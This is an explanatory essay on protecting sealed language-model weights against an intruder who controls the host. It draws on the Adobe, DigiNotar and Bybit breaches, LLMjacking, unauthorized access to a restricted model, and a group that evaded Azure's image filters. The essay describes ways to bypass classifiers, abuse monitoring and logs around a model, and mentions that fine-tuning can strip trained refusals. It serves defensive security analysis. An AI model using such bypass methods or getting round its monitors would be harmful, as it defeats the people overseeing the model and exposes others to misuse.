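# Using Sealed Model Weights Through a Compromised Host

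## What sealed hardware protects and what it leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The developer trains it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting a long list of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts that text well. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The weights enter a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, called the model's architecture, and the two together determine what the model does. Anyone who has both can run the model without anyone's permission. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and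 a thief who copies the weights gets the product of that spending.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes the tokens of a prompt and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Inference leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them through further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it, for example, to specialise a model or train it to refuse dangerous requests. Because such refusals are often encoded in the weights, more fine-tuning can remove them. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few examples were enough to do this, with no loss of capability.

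A developer can encrypt weights on disk or in transit over a network. Encryption stops helping once the model runs, because the computation needs the actual values. Homomorphic encryption would allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere in the machine, and their safety depends on what protects that place.

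### Hardware that computes with a secret

Software publishers faced the same problem with cryptographic keys long before language models. A publisher signs its programs with a private key so that customers' computers can check where a program came from, but anyone who reads the key can sign as the publisher. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds the key. The host, meaning the computer and software around the device, sends the HSM a short digest of the program. The HSM computes the signature internally and returns only the signature, and its interface has no command for outputting the key. A small specialised device is enough because the key is tiny and the calculation is short.

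A trusted execution environment (TEE) serves the same purpose inside a general-purpose processor. The hardware encrypts a region of memory and decrypts its contents only when the computation needs them. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects data and code even on a machine with a compromised operating system. Breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features are off inside the region. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code is running. For a language model, these protections must also cover the GPU, the separate chip that does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA, the main maker of such chips, builds the feature into its recent GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the factory fuses a private signing key into the silicon, where neither software nor firmware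 nor the host can read it. In the same post, NVIDIA reports that the protection reduced throughput by between 1 and 7.5 percent on a model with 397 billion parameters. This is the vendor's own benchmark, but if it is roughly right, the slowdown is a poor reason not to use the protection.

Attestation also controls how the weights enter the protected environment. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner encrypts the weights and specifies which hardware, firmware and software may receive the key. On startup, the protected environment requests the key from a key service. The service sends a fresh random number, so that evidence from an earlier exchange cannot be reused, and the environment returns signed evidence about its processor, GPU, software and settings. If the evidence matches the owner's policy, the service sends the key over a secure channel. The environment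 then decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting requests.

Gekker and colleagues doubt that TEEs can withstand attacks by the most capable states. A TEE deployment relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Their alternative is the secure weight module (SWM), a proposed device that would store the weights and carry out all inference inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would use fixed hardware for the operations that inference requires, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in a write-once store. Inputs and intermediate results would have a separate area, and the pathways between it and the weight store would carry no weight data. A separate monitor would check that the chip executes only valid operations, and the enclosure would erase its secrets if it detected an intrusion.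 The host would have access only to a minimal interface "for inference and potentially other functions".

The SWM is still a research agenda. An HSM encloses a relatively simple cryptographic circuit, but an SWM would have to enclose something like a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues think the complete device is likely several years from production, and they report estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. They class the SWM as a measure for security level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for model weight security. A separate draft standard covers that level.

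### Holding a secret and commanding its use

The HSM, the TEE and the SWM are all sealed modules, meaning that each computes with a secret that should never leave it. Anyone who can read an ordinary file of weights can also run it. A sealed module separates these two abilities. Nobody outside can read the weights, but somebody must still be able to command the module to use them, and those commands pass through the host. In 2012, intruders who could not read Adobe's signing key still got its signing service to sign malware with it.

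Sealing the weights greatly limits an intruder. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines indefinitely, out of the owner's sight, fine-tune away its refusals and pass copies on. An intruder who can only send commands needs the owner's hardware for every answer and loses the model when the owner cuts the connection. Clever prompts may get round the refusals for a while, but, as Gekker and colleagues observe, they do not yield an unconstrained copy. These limits are good reason to seal the weights, but sealing does not reduce the harm an intruder can do while the connection lasts.

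Attestation does not stop a compromised host from using the sealed model either. It verifies which code is running on which hardware, but not who is sending requests to that code. NVIDIA calls it "typically a one-time startup event", so once the workload is running, individual inference requests go through without it.

### What the intruder controls

The threat model assumes an intruder with full administrative control of the host, including its operating system, disks and network connections. The intruder can therefore read, alter, delay or repeat anything that crosses the host in readable form, and use any password or access token stored on the host. They can also write their own requests, keep every answer, change the settings that the host passes to the module, and switch the module off.

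The intruder cannot read memory inside the seal, obtain the keys that decrypt the weights or sign attestations, or change the code that runs there. The seal also withstands physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through such things as timing or power consumption. These assumptions are generous to the defender. They isolate what the intruder can still gain when the seal holds, which better sealing cannot prevent.

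Customers can keep their conversations private by encrypting their prompts all the way to the protected environment, so that the intruder sees only scrambled text. The intruder can still open an encrypted session of their own, unless something inside the protected environment can detect that they aren't authorized. If the software authorized to send requests runs on the compromised host, the intruder also has its credentials.

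### NVIDIA's threat model for proprietary models

NVIDIA's 2026 guidance for running proprietary models on machines their owners don't operate addresses many of the same issues. The developer sends an encrypted model to a customer, such as a bank or hospital, which runs it in its own data centre. According to NVIDIA, both sides benefit because the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer keeps its data in-house and depends less on metered access to the developer's servers.

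NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats everyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, from the host's administrator to the support staff, as someone who should not see the weights, the model keys or the decrypted memory. It lists four things that the design protects against:

- a host administrator who reads the protected memory
- an attacker who pulls unencrypted weights off the disk
- the extraction of keys from the machine's ordinary secret stores
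- standard debugging or administrative tools attached to the running workload

NVIDIA's design does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's own provider, vulnerable inference code inside the protected environment, or an application that logs its users' prompts. It also does not cover a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels, or physical attacks. The operator can still cut the power or block the network, so availability depends on trusting the operator. A parallel edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for clusters managed with Kubernetes, has nearly identical lists. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also excludes network connections between applications.

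NVIDIA lists a well-formed request from the wrong person under neither the protections nor the exclusions. Its division of responsibilities covers such requests. The customer decides who may call the model, where the answers may go and what the logs retain, and the application's developer builds the gateway and the authorization checks. This division is sensible when the threat is a curious administrator who wants the weights, but it is weaker against an intruder on the customer's machines, because the gateway may well run on one of them. NVIDIA also warns that environment variables and configuration settings from the cluster's management software can be manipulated unless the operator provisions them as sealed secrets. If a cap of a thousand requests an hour is stored in an ordinary setting, the intruder can edit it.

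In this design, as NVIDIA stresses, the model's provider does not see the inputs or outputs. Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, but it means the provider, which has the most to lose if the model is misused, cannot read the traffic to look for misuse. A provider that serves the model from its own data centre can at least meter its customers and look for odd patterns, but when the model runs on a customer's premises, the provider has to rely on the customer or on any checks it built into the sealed code.

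### What a perfect seal still gives away

Suppose that the seal has no flaw at all. The intruder can choose inputs and read outputs, and learns nothing else. Computer scientists call this oracle access, and it has a precise theory, which comes from work on a different problem. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, asked whether one can rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can make sense of its code. Their ideal is the "virtual black box": whatever someone can efficiently compute from the rewritten program, they could also compute from oracle access to the original. In symbols, let C be the original program (strictly, a circuit) and O(C) the rewritten one. For every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every C,

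|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(size of C) = 1]| ≤ ε

The adversary A receives the full text of the rewritten program and tries to decide some yes-or-no question about it. The simulator S receives only the program's size and query access to the program, denoted by the superscript C. ε is negligible, meaning that as programs get larger, it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in their size. If the inequality holds, having the code gives the adversary practically no advantage over being able to run it.

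Barak and colleagues prove that no software method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than oracle access, which allows someone only to submit inputs and see outputs. Their proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can feed it to another program. Suppose one program outputs a secret string b when its input is a secret string a, and outputs zeros otherwise. A second program takes any program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns a into b. Someone with the code of both, however scrambled, can run the second on the first and get a 1. Someone with only oracle access to the pair has almost no chance of finding an input that yields anything except zeros. With some further work, the two programs can be combined into one that no method can obfuscate. This is a decent argument for hardware, since a sealed module never reveals its code and so provides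 by design a protection that software cannot provide for every program.

Even an ideal black box does not hide what its answers reveal. Barak and colleagues note that if a learner can reconstruct a function exactly from queries, the function trivially satisfies the definition of obfuscation, because the reconstruction itself counts as the obfuscated version.

For example, a sealed module computes f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + c, with secret values w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1, w₃ = 5 and c = 4. An intruder knows the form of the function but none of these values. The input (0, 0, 0) returns 4, which is c. The input (1, 0, 0) returns 6, so w₁ is 2. The input (0, 1, 0) returns 3, which gives w₂ = −1, and (0, 0, 1) returns 9, which gives w₃ = 5. Four queries recover every secret, and a function of this form with n inputs would take n + 1. Thicker shielding would not have helped, because the intruder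 never had to breach the seal.

If the program with the secret strings a and b is behind the same seal, and a is 128 random bits, an intruder who makes a trillion guesses has about a one in 3 × 10²⁶ chance of finding a. How much leaks depends on the function inside, not on the quality of the seal. HSMs do well here because cryptographers designed their functions to resist this kind of attack. With a sound signature scheme, an attacker can collect signatures on messages of their choice and still be unable to forge a signature on a new one.

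Language models come with no such assurance. They are far more complicated than a linear function, so recovering every weight from answers alone looks harder. But an intruder may not need every weight, since a model that behaves much the same will often do. Gekker and colleagues concede that even with an SWM, an attacker could use the outputs for distillation, which means training a separate model to reproduce the sealed one's behaviour. They write that preventing this "remains an open problem for many AI use cases". They also note that HSMs are backed by decades of cryptographic research, while AI inference has no equivalent body of work. They want researchers to try remedies including returning only the most likely tokens instead of the full set of scores, adding calibrated noise, and monitoring queries for signs of extraction.

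The theory leaves the defender one option, which is to limit the number and content of the module's answers. The simulator in the definition may ask any number of questions up to a polynomial in the program's size, but a real module can allow fewer. If the linear module had stopped after three answers, infinitely many candidate functions would have remained. Such limits can therefore provide protection that sealing cannot, as long as the intruder cannot switch them off.

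An intruder who controls the host needs only inference, the one command every deployed module must offer, to use or copy the model. Altering the model requires a command that changes the weights or adds to them. An inference-only module with a write-once store would have no such command, but a sealed service that fine-tunes models for its customers would.

| Aim | Command the intruder needs | What the intruder has after losing access |
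|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Inference, on prompts of the intruder's choosing | The answers already received, and whatever the intruder did with them |
| Copy the model | Inference in bulk, with the answers saved as training examples | A separate model on the intruder's own hardware that imitates the sealed one |
| Alter the model | Fine-tuning, or another command that changes the stored weights or adds to them | No copy, but a changed model behind the seal until the owner restores a clean version |

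## How intruders signed malware with Adobe's sealed key

Adobe kept the private key that signed its Windows programs in an HSM. In July 2012 intruders used that key to get valid signatures on their own malware, without ever reading the key. Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, published an account on 27 September 2012, and *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) reprinted its central passage the next day. The account deserves some caution because Adobe was describing its own failure and was still investigating it. Esler trusted Arkin personally but warned that the extent of the damage was still unknown.

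### From a foothold to a signature

A build server turns programmers' source code into finished programs. Adobe's build server also had to get those programs signed, so it had permission to send requests to a central signing service, which signed the programs with the key in the HSM.

The intruders began on one Adobe machine and, according to Arkin, used "standard advanced persistent threat (APT) tactics" to move from there to a build server. Groups that use these tactics settle into a network and patiently move from machine to machine. Adobe later found malware on the build server. The server's configuration did not meet Adobe's own standards, and the process for granting access to the signing service had failed to catch this.

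The intruders used the build server to request signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", and the service supplied them. This took some knowledge of the company but no cryptographic skill. Aitel (2012) remarked in *Code signing FTW!*, on the day of the disclosure, that the intruders had known enough to find and use Adobe's custom signing interface.

Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three signed files and the time of each signature. On the evening of 25 July the intruders signed myGeeksmail.dll, apparently a malicious add-on for web server software. At 8:44 the next evening they signed libeay32.dll, a common encryption library. Twenty-seven seconds later they signed PwDump7.exe, which uses that library and extracts Windows password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack).

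PwDump7 was already in circulation without Adobe's signature. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012), a post from the security company F-Secure, mentions a limited number of sightings. Signing the file gave the intruders Adobe's name on it. Signed programs can often get past the Windows measures meant to block the installation of malicious code, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Signed Malware*. One reader of Esler's post guessed that the target was a server configured to run only programs from trusted publishers, which would explain why the intruders signed a publicly available tool.

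### How Adobe found out and what it revoked

Zetter reports in *Hackers Breached Adobe Server in Order to Sign Their Malware* that Adobe learned of the misuse on 12 September, when an unnamed outside party sent it samples. That was seven weeks after the earliest known malicious signature. Security specialists call this interval the dwell time, meaning how long an intruder can misuse a system before someone cuts off access.

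The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reports that Adobe shut down its signing infrastructure within minutes of receiving the PwDump7 sample. Adobe then set up an interim service in which people checked, offline, that every file awaiting a signature was genuine Adobe software. CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities* describes this service as a "clean-room" infrastructure, which Adobe used to re-sign its recent programs while it designed a permanent replacement.

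Adobe also had to deal with the signatures already issued. A signature comes with a certificate, a public document that ties the signing key to its owner, and the owner can have the certificate revoked so that other computers stop trusting it. On 4 October Adobe revoked the certificate for all code signed after midnight GMT on 10 July, about two weeks before the first known malicious signature. Software signed before the cut-off stayed valid, and Adobe issued updates with a new certificate for the affected products.

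Revoking the certificate for everything it had signed would have affected a lot of legitimate software. Stevens (2012) published a tool that searches a computer for programs signed with a certificate that has a given fingerprint. On his own machine, he found Flash components and an Adobe Reader library signed with Adobe's certificate. Even with the cut-off date, Adobe waited a week after its announcement before revoking the certificate. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was to give customers time to prepare.

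Revocation was also less effective than it sounds. In a statement quoted by another reader of Esler's post, Arkin said Adobe had found in internal tests that moving the certificate to Windows' list of untrusted certificates did not stop the malicious utilities from running. The Next Web explains that administrators had to block each file individually, using its digest. The practical harm was probably small, since F-Secure had not seen any of the signed files among its customers. But F-Secure might have missed an attack aimed at a handful of targets, which is how Arkin thought intruders would use such tools.

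### Why the HSM worked as designed

An Adobe spokeswoman told iTnews that the company kept its signing keys in HSMs in physically secure facilities, and that the key used to sign the malware had not left its HSM (*Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*). There is no reason to doubt this, because the intruders went through a build server, which they would not have needed to do if they had the key.

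The HSM kept the key secret and computed correct signatures, which was all it was designed to do. An HSM signs a digest, a short string of bits computed from the file, and the digest of a password stealer looks as random as the digest of a PDF reader. Any check on which files to sign therefore had to happen in the signing service in front of the HSM. That service could only verify that a machine with permission had sent a correctly formed request, and by then the intruders controlled such a machine.

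Adobe had restricted what this build server could read much more tightly than what it could get signed. The server's account could read the source code of only one product, which was not Flash Player or Reader. Adobe reviewed every change made to that code and found no tampering. In the signing system, the server could only request signatures, but the key that produced them also signed Flash and Reader, as the files on Stevens's computer show. A server that built one minor product could therefore get a file signed with the same key as Adobe's most widely installed programs.

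Because the HSM kept the intruders from copying the key, they could sign nothing more once Adobe switched off the signing service. With a copy, they could have continued signing elsewhere.

### DigiNotar and the keys left switched on

A year earlier, an intruder had done something similar to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities sign certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use these certificates to tell the real site from an impostor. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report on the breach by the security company Fox-IT, is much more detailed than Adobe's statement.

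The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through other compromised machines into the network segment that held the certificate servers and their HSM. The intruder first tried to create rogue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates and warn that the list is incomplete.

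As a safeguard, DigiNotar's HSM would not use a key until someone had activated it with a smartcard. But once a key was active, anyone who controlled the server could use it, including the intruder. Log entries indicated that some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which they could do only with an active key. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had used the cards. The one card it could account for, which belonged to an authority for retail payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

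The smartcard required a person to approve the start of each session, but not each signature. Startup attestation of a sealed model has the same weakness, because it doesn't check each later use of the model.

DigiNotar's cleanup was harder than Adobe's. The intruder had full administrative rights on all eight certificate servers, which also held DigiNotar's logs, and Fox-IT found evidence that the logs had been tampered with. They could therefore suggest misuse but not rule it out. The software may also have been able to issue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Adobe could keep everything signed before 10 July, but DigiNotar had no such cutoff date, so industry standards required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities.

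DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August someone publicly posted a rogue certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and the records of those checks contained 298,140 different internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat this as a very rough estimate of the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never check. A change to DigiNotar's validity-checking server cancelled the remaining rogue certificates on 1 September, more than five weeks after the intruder had apparently left.

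### Bybit and the approvers who saw the wrong transaction

Under Adobe's interim remedy, a person checked signing requests before the key was used. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how such a check can fail.

Bybit kept Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that needed approval from at least three signers to move funds, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions through a web interface from another company, Safe. On 21 February 2025, they reviewed and signed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction gave attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took Ether worth $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

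The attackers had started with one of Safe's developers, who downloaded a booby-trapped project whose name suggested a stock-market simulator, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. They stole credentials from the developer's computer and used them to work inside Safe's cloud account from 5 to 17 February, keeping to the developer's usual hours to avoid notice. On 19 February they altered the code that Safe's website sent to users' browsers so that it would manipulate only transactions from Bybit's wallet. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft.

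According to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, the security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, had found no compromise of the exchange's own infrastructure by the time it reported. The attackers didn't need to steal the signers' keys, because the signers used the keys for them. Cryptocurrency holders often keep their keys in hardware wallets, which, like an HSM, sign without revealing the key. Such a device protects against this trick only if its own screen shows what the transaction will actually do and its owner reads and understands it.

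Requiring more signers would not have helped much either. Approvals from several people reduce risk when each person checks independently, but everyone who looked at Safe's interface would have seen the same false transfer. Adobe's checks took place offline, and the Safe case suggests that this matters at least as much as having a human do the checking. If a reviewer sees a request only through the compromised host, the intruder controls what the reviewer sees.

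### What NIST asks of a signing service

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), published by NIST, the US standards institute, and written jointly with the National Security Agency, lists the theft of a signing key and the signing of unauthorized or malicious code as separate threats. According to the guidance, the second can result from an honest mistake, an insider, or an intrusion into the systems that develop or sign software. Adobe's case was such an intrusion. An HSM protects only against theft of the key, so the guidance treats it as one measure among many.

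Several recommendations concern who may ask for a signature. An organisation should keep a list of everyone who can submit code and the projects each may submit it for, and review the list regularly. The people who administer the signing system should be different from those who submit code. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that organisations "consider requiring two people to approve code", or requiring multi-factor authentication, which demands proof of identity beyond a password. An automated build server cannot easily supply that proof unless a person steps in or the proof is stored on the server, where an intruder can use it too.

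Other recommendations cover the code and the surrounding system. Organisations should review code before signing it. The HSM should have minimal functions, ideally little more than signing, and the signing system should be as isolated as possible from other networks. A separate system should sign routine test builds, using keys that customers' computers do not trust. This last measure takes little effort and is useful because most build servers then never need access to the trusted key.

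Cooper and colleagues also want organisations to audit each use of the key, review the logs for unusual activity, and protect the logs so that an intruder who breaches the signing system cannot overwrite past entries. DigiNotar's logs lacked that protection. If Adobe had regularly compared the signatures it issued with the programs it released, it might have found three unexplained signatures long before September.

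The recommendations are sensible, but most of them depend on features of code signing that make misuse easier to catch. A software company knows its release schedule, and someone there can tell whether a given file belongs to a release.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

An intruder who controls a sealed model's host is in much the same position as the intruders on Adobe's build server. But the two cases are quite different in what the intruder has gained by the time the owner cuts off access, and in how likely the owner is to notice.

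Three signatures are known in Adobe's case. A person could have checked all of them in minutes against a clear standard, which was whether the file came from Adobe's own development process. If a model service receives a million prompts a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, reading them all would take about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 people working eight-hour days. Those reviewers would also lack a standard as clear as Adobe's, because a programmer who has to fix a flaw in a piece of software and someone who plans to exploit it may send identical prompts asking the model to find it. Organisations can still require two people to approve rare and drastic operations on a model, but they cannot require this for each answer.

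Signing malware also leaves evidence with other people, because signed malware helps an attacker only when it reaches a computer that checks the signature, and every copy carries the certificate's fingerprint. That is how someone outside Adobe could recognise the misuse, and how Stevens could search his own disk for the certificate. Researchers quoted by Schneier used the same evidence to count 189 malware samples with valid signatures from compromised certificates. Detection is still imperfect. It took seven weeks in Adobe's case, and 109 of the certificates in the researchers' count were still valid. An intruder using a sealed model, by contrast, can read its answer, act on it and delete it without showing it to anyone. If the only record is a log on the compromised host, the intruder can delete that as well.

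The owner of a signing key can also take back part of what the intruder gained by revoking trust in the signatures, at least on computers that check for revocation. Cancelling an intruder's account with a model doesn't take back the answers. If the model has explained how to break into a particular system, the explanation is still correct. In this respect inference is closer to the Bybit transfer, which nobody could undo by revoking a key.

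Collecting signatures does not help an attacker sign without the hardware security module (HSM), unless badly designed commands leak the key. DigiNotar's intruder collected at least 531 certificates and still needed DigiNotar's HSM to sign the next one. A model's answers, however, are examples of the ability its owner wants to keep exclusive. One answer reveals very little of that ability, but an attacker can use a large collection to train another model through distillation.

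All of this makes a sealed model harder to protect than a sealed signing key, but a cap on the number of requests, nearly useless for a signing key, can give a model real protection. A single signature can be worth a great deal to an attacker. One false certificate exposed roughly 300,000 people, and the signers' approval of one transaction cost Bybit more than a billion dollars. A limit of ten signatures a day would not have hindered Adobe's intruders, who are known to have used only three in two days. Most individual answers from a model are worth far less, and copying its abilities takes a great many of them.

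## What an intruder gains by running the sealed model

Suppose a bank runs a sealed model in its own data centre, and an employee asks it to summarise a contract. The employee's application sends the prompt to a gateway, a server that checks who is asking, counts the request against a quota and often screens the text. The gateway may also add a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the model receives before the user's words. A load balancer and a scheduler then pick a machine with free capacity, and the host on that machine passes the prompt to the sealed module. The answer returns by the same route, and the gateway often screens it too.

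What an intruder can do depends on which of these points they control and whether they can read the prompt there. Cohere, a language model developer, sells a service in which customers encrypt their prompts all the way to the protected environment. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, an observer on the route can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for.

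| Point on the route | What an intruder there can read | What they can insert or change | What they can suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' access keys, and any prompts and answers the gateway can read | Requests in a customer's name; the system prompt; quotas | Screening and log entries |
| Load balancer and scheduler | Readable prompts and answers; for encrypted ones, only timing, size and destination | Readable prompts and answers; the order of requests | Any request or answer |
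| Host | Whatever enters or leaves the module in readable form | Requests of their own, which never pass the gateway; settings such as the maximum length of an answer | Logs and counters on the host; the module itself, by switching it off |
| Sealed module | Nothing, if the seal holds | Nothing | Nothing |

The host is the most useful of these points because requests that start there skip the bank's gateway, which could work perfectly and still have no record of them. Gateways are also a realistic target. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker exploited a flaw in a widely available gateway program to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. The bank also cannot assume that its alarms would go off. In NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the party that runs the host also runs monitoring and incident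 response, so an intruder with that party's rights may control both.

Encrypting prompts all the way to the module also hides them from the gateway, so the gateway can't screen them. A provider that wants both privacy and screening has to move the screening inside the sealed module.

### Safeguards that fail with the host

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and it described the safeguards around them when it sued a group of people for misusing the service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), they include:

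- an account check, in which the customer presents a secret key of 52 characters or signs in through an identity service
- classifiers, which are separate models that score prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and can block an answer before the customer sees it
- automatic rewriting of prompts for images, to make them safer
- abuse monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and refers flagged ones to staff, who can suspend the account
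- storage of prompts and answers for up to 30 days, except for customers whom Microsoft has allowed to switch monitoring off

All of these are separate from the model's weights. They usually run as ordinary software around the model, as the system prompt does, so an intruder who sends requests straight to the sealed module bypasses them all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a model in roughly this condition. In an account of an incident during its tests, AISI mentions using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. A developer can prevent an intruder from bypassing the classifiers by placing them inside the protected environment and refusing any request that has not passed them.

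Safeguards that the developer trained into the weights survive a compromised host. The model still tends to refuse dangerous requests, and it may also lack dangerous knowledge because the developer left that material out of the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E, and no prompt can retrieve an image that was not in that data. The protection is only partial, though. Microsoft alleges that the people it sued used its service to make thousands of harmful images, some of them sexually explicit.

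Trained refusals are also weaker without other safeguards. A customer who keeps probing for a prompt that works will probably trigger the abuse monitoring and lose the account. An intruder on the host can try thousands of variations, deleting the record of each, and needs only one to work.

### Free computing capacity

People who steal access to models have mostly wanted computing time that someone else pays for. The security company Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for the unauthorized use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed access points. In the first case it documented, Sysdig estimated that the victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). The intruders checked the account's logging settings, probably to avoid detection. They could also have locked the paying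 customer out by using up the account's quota.

Thefts in 2026 have been much larger. In November, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, reported that some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day and some reached $1 million before the intruders lost access, according to Help Net Security. In one case, a supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. Jamie Collier, an adviser in the Google group, said in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* that his team saw only a handful of such incidents early in the year and now sees an entire ecosystem.

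Intruders can also act very quickly. GBHackers (2025) reports that when researchers at Entro Labs deliberately left working cloud keys on public websites, attackers began testing them after 17 minutes on average. In an incident in May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service capped the rate of further requests. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam reports that the security company CrowdStrike, which investigated, believes many of the requests came from a reseller's customers. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. Each looked ordinary by itself, and only their number and speed revealed the intrusion.

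These intruders had a customer's credentials and did not need to control the provider's machines. The provider's meters and rate limits still applied to them, but a stolen account can be enough to loosen a limit. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who used the victim's cloud account to apply for a larger GPU allowance. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that were switched off in the victim's account.

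Much of the stolen access ends up for sale. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying Financial Times reporting, mentions discounts of up to 97 percent and sellers who promise a free replacement if the developer blocks an account.

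Most of these buyers could have had the same models legally for a few hundred dollars a month. They save money and are somewhat less exposed to the developer's checks on its customers. The victim suffers a loss, but other people are not in much more danger unless the model is one the buyers could not otherwise have obtained.

### A model that few people may use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to a summary of the report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the outsiders belonged to a private Discord group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used that member's access and leaked information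 about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was. They still had access when Bloomberg published.

The evidence of unauthorized access is fairly good. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter but also had screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also reports the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but that claim has less support.

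By all accounts the group did nothing worse with Mythos than build simple websites. The harm was slight because of who the intruders happened to be. Nobody in the group is reported to have had the weights, so protecting them better would have made no difference. A restricted release depends on control over who can send requests. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that China must already have got in, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this case.

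### Use with the filters weakened

The lawsuit in which Microsoft described its safeguards concerns a group it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was generating prohibited images with keys stolen from several of its customers. It sued in December and named four defendants the following February. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into people who wrote the software, people who adapted it and sold access, and people who used it, often to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. This is one side's account in a court case, but Microsoft could draw on its own records of the requests.

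The defendants did not control Microsoft's servers, so they could not turn off the filters and had to find ways around them. According to the complaint, their software tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts and showed users when the service had rejected one, which helped users learn what would get through. An intruder on the host could have avoided this work if the filters ran outside the seal.

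Azure also labels each generated image with the service that made it. The defendants' system could remove this label, which someone passing off a fake photograph as real would prefer not to have. Adobe's intruders had to keep the signature on their malware, because without it the malware would have lost the advantage they broke in to get.

A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The seizure disrupted the business, but it could not take back the images already distributed.

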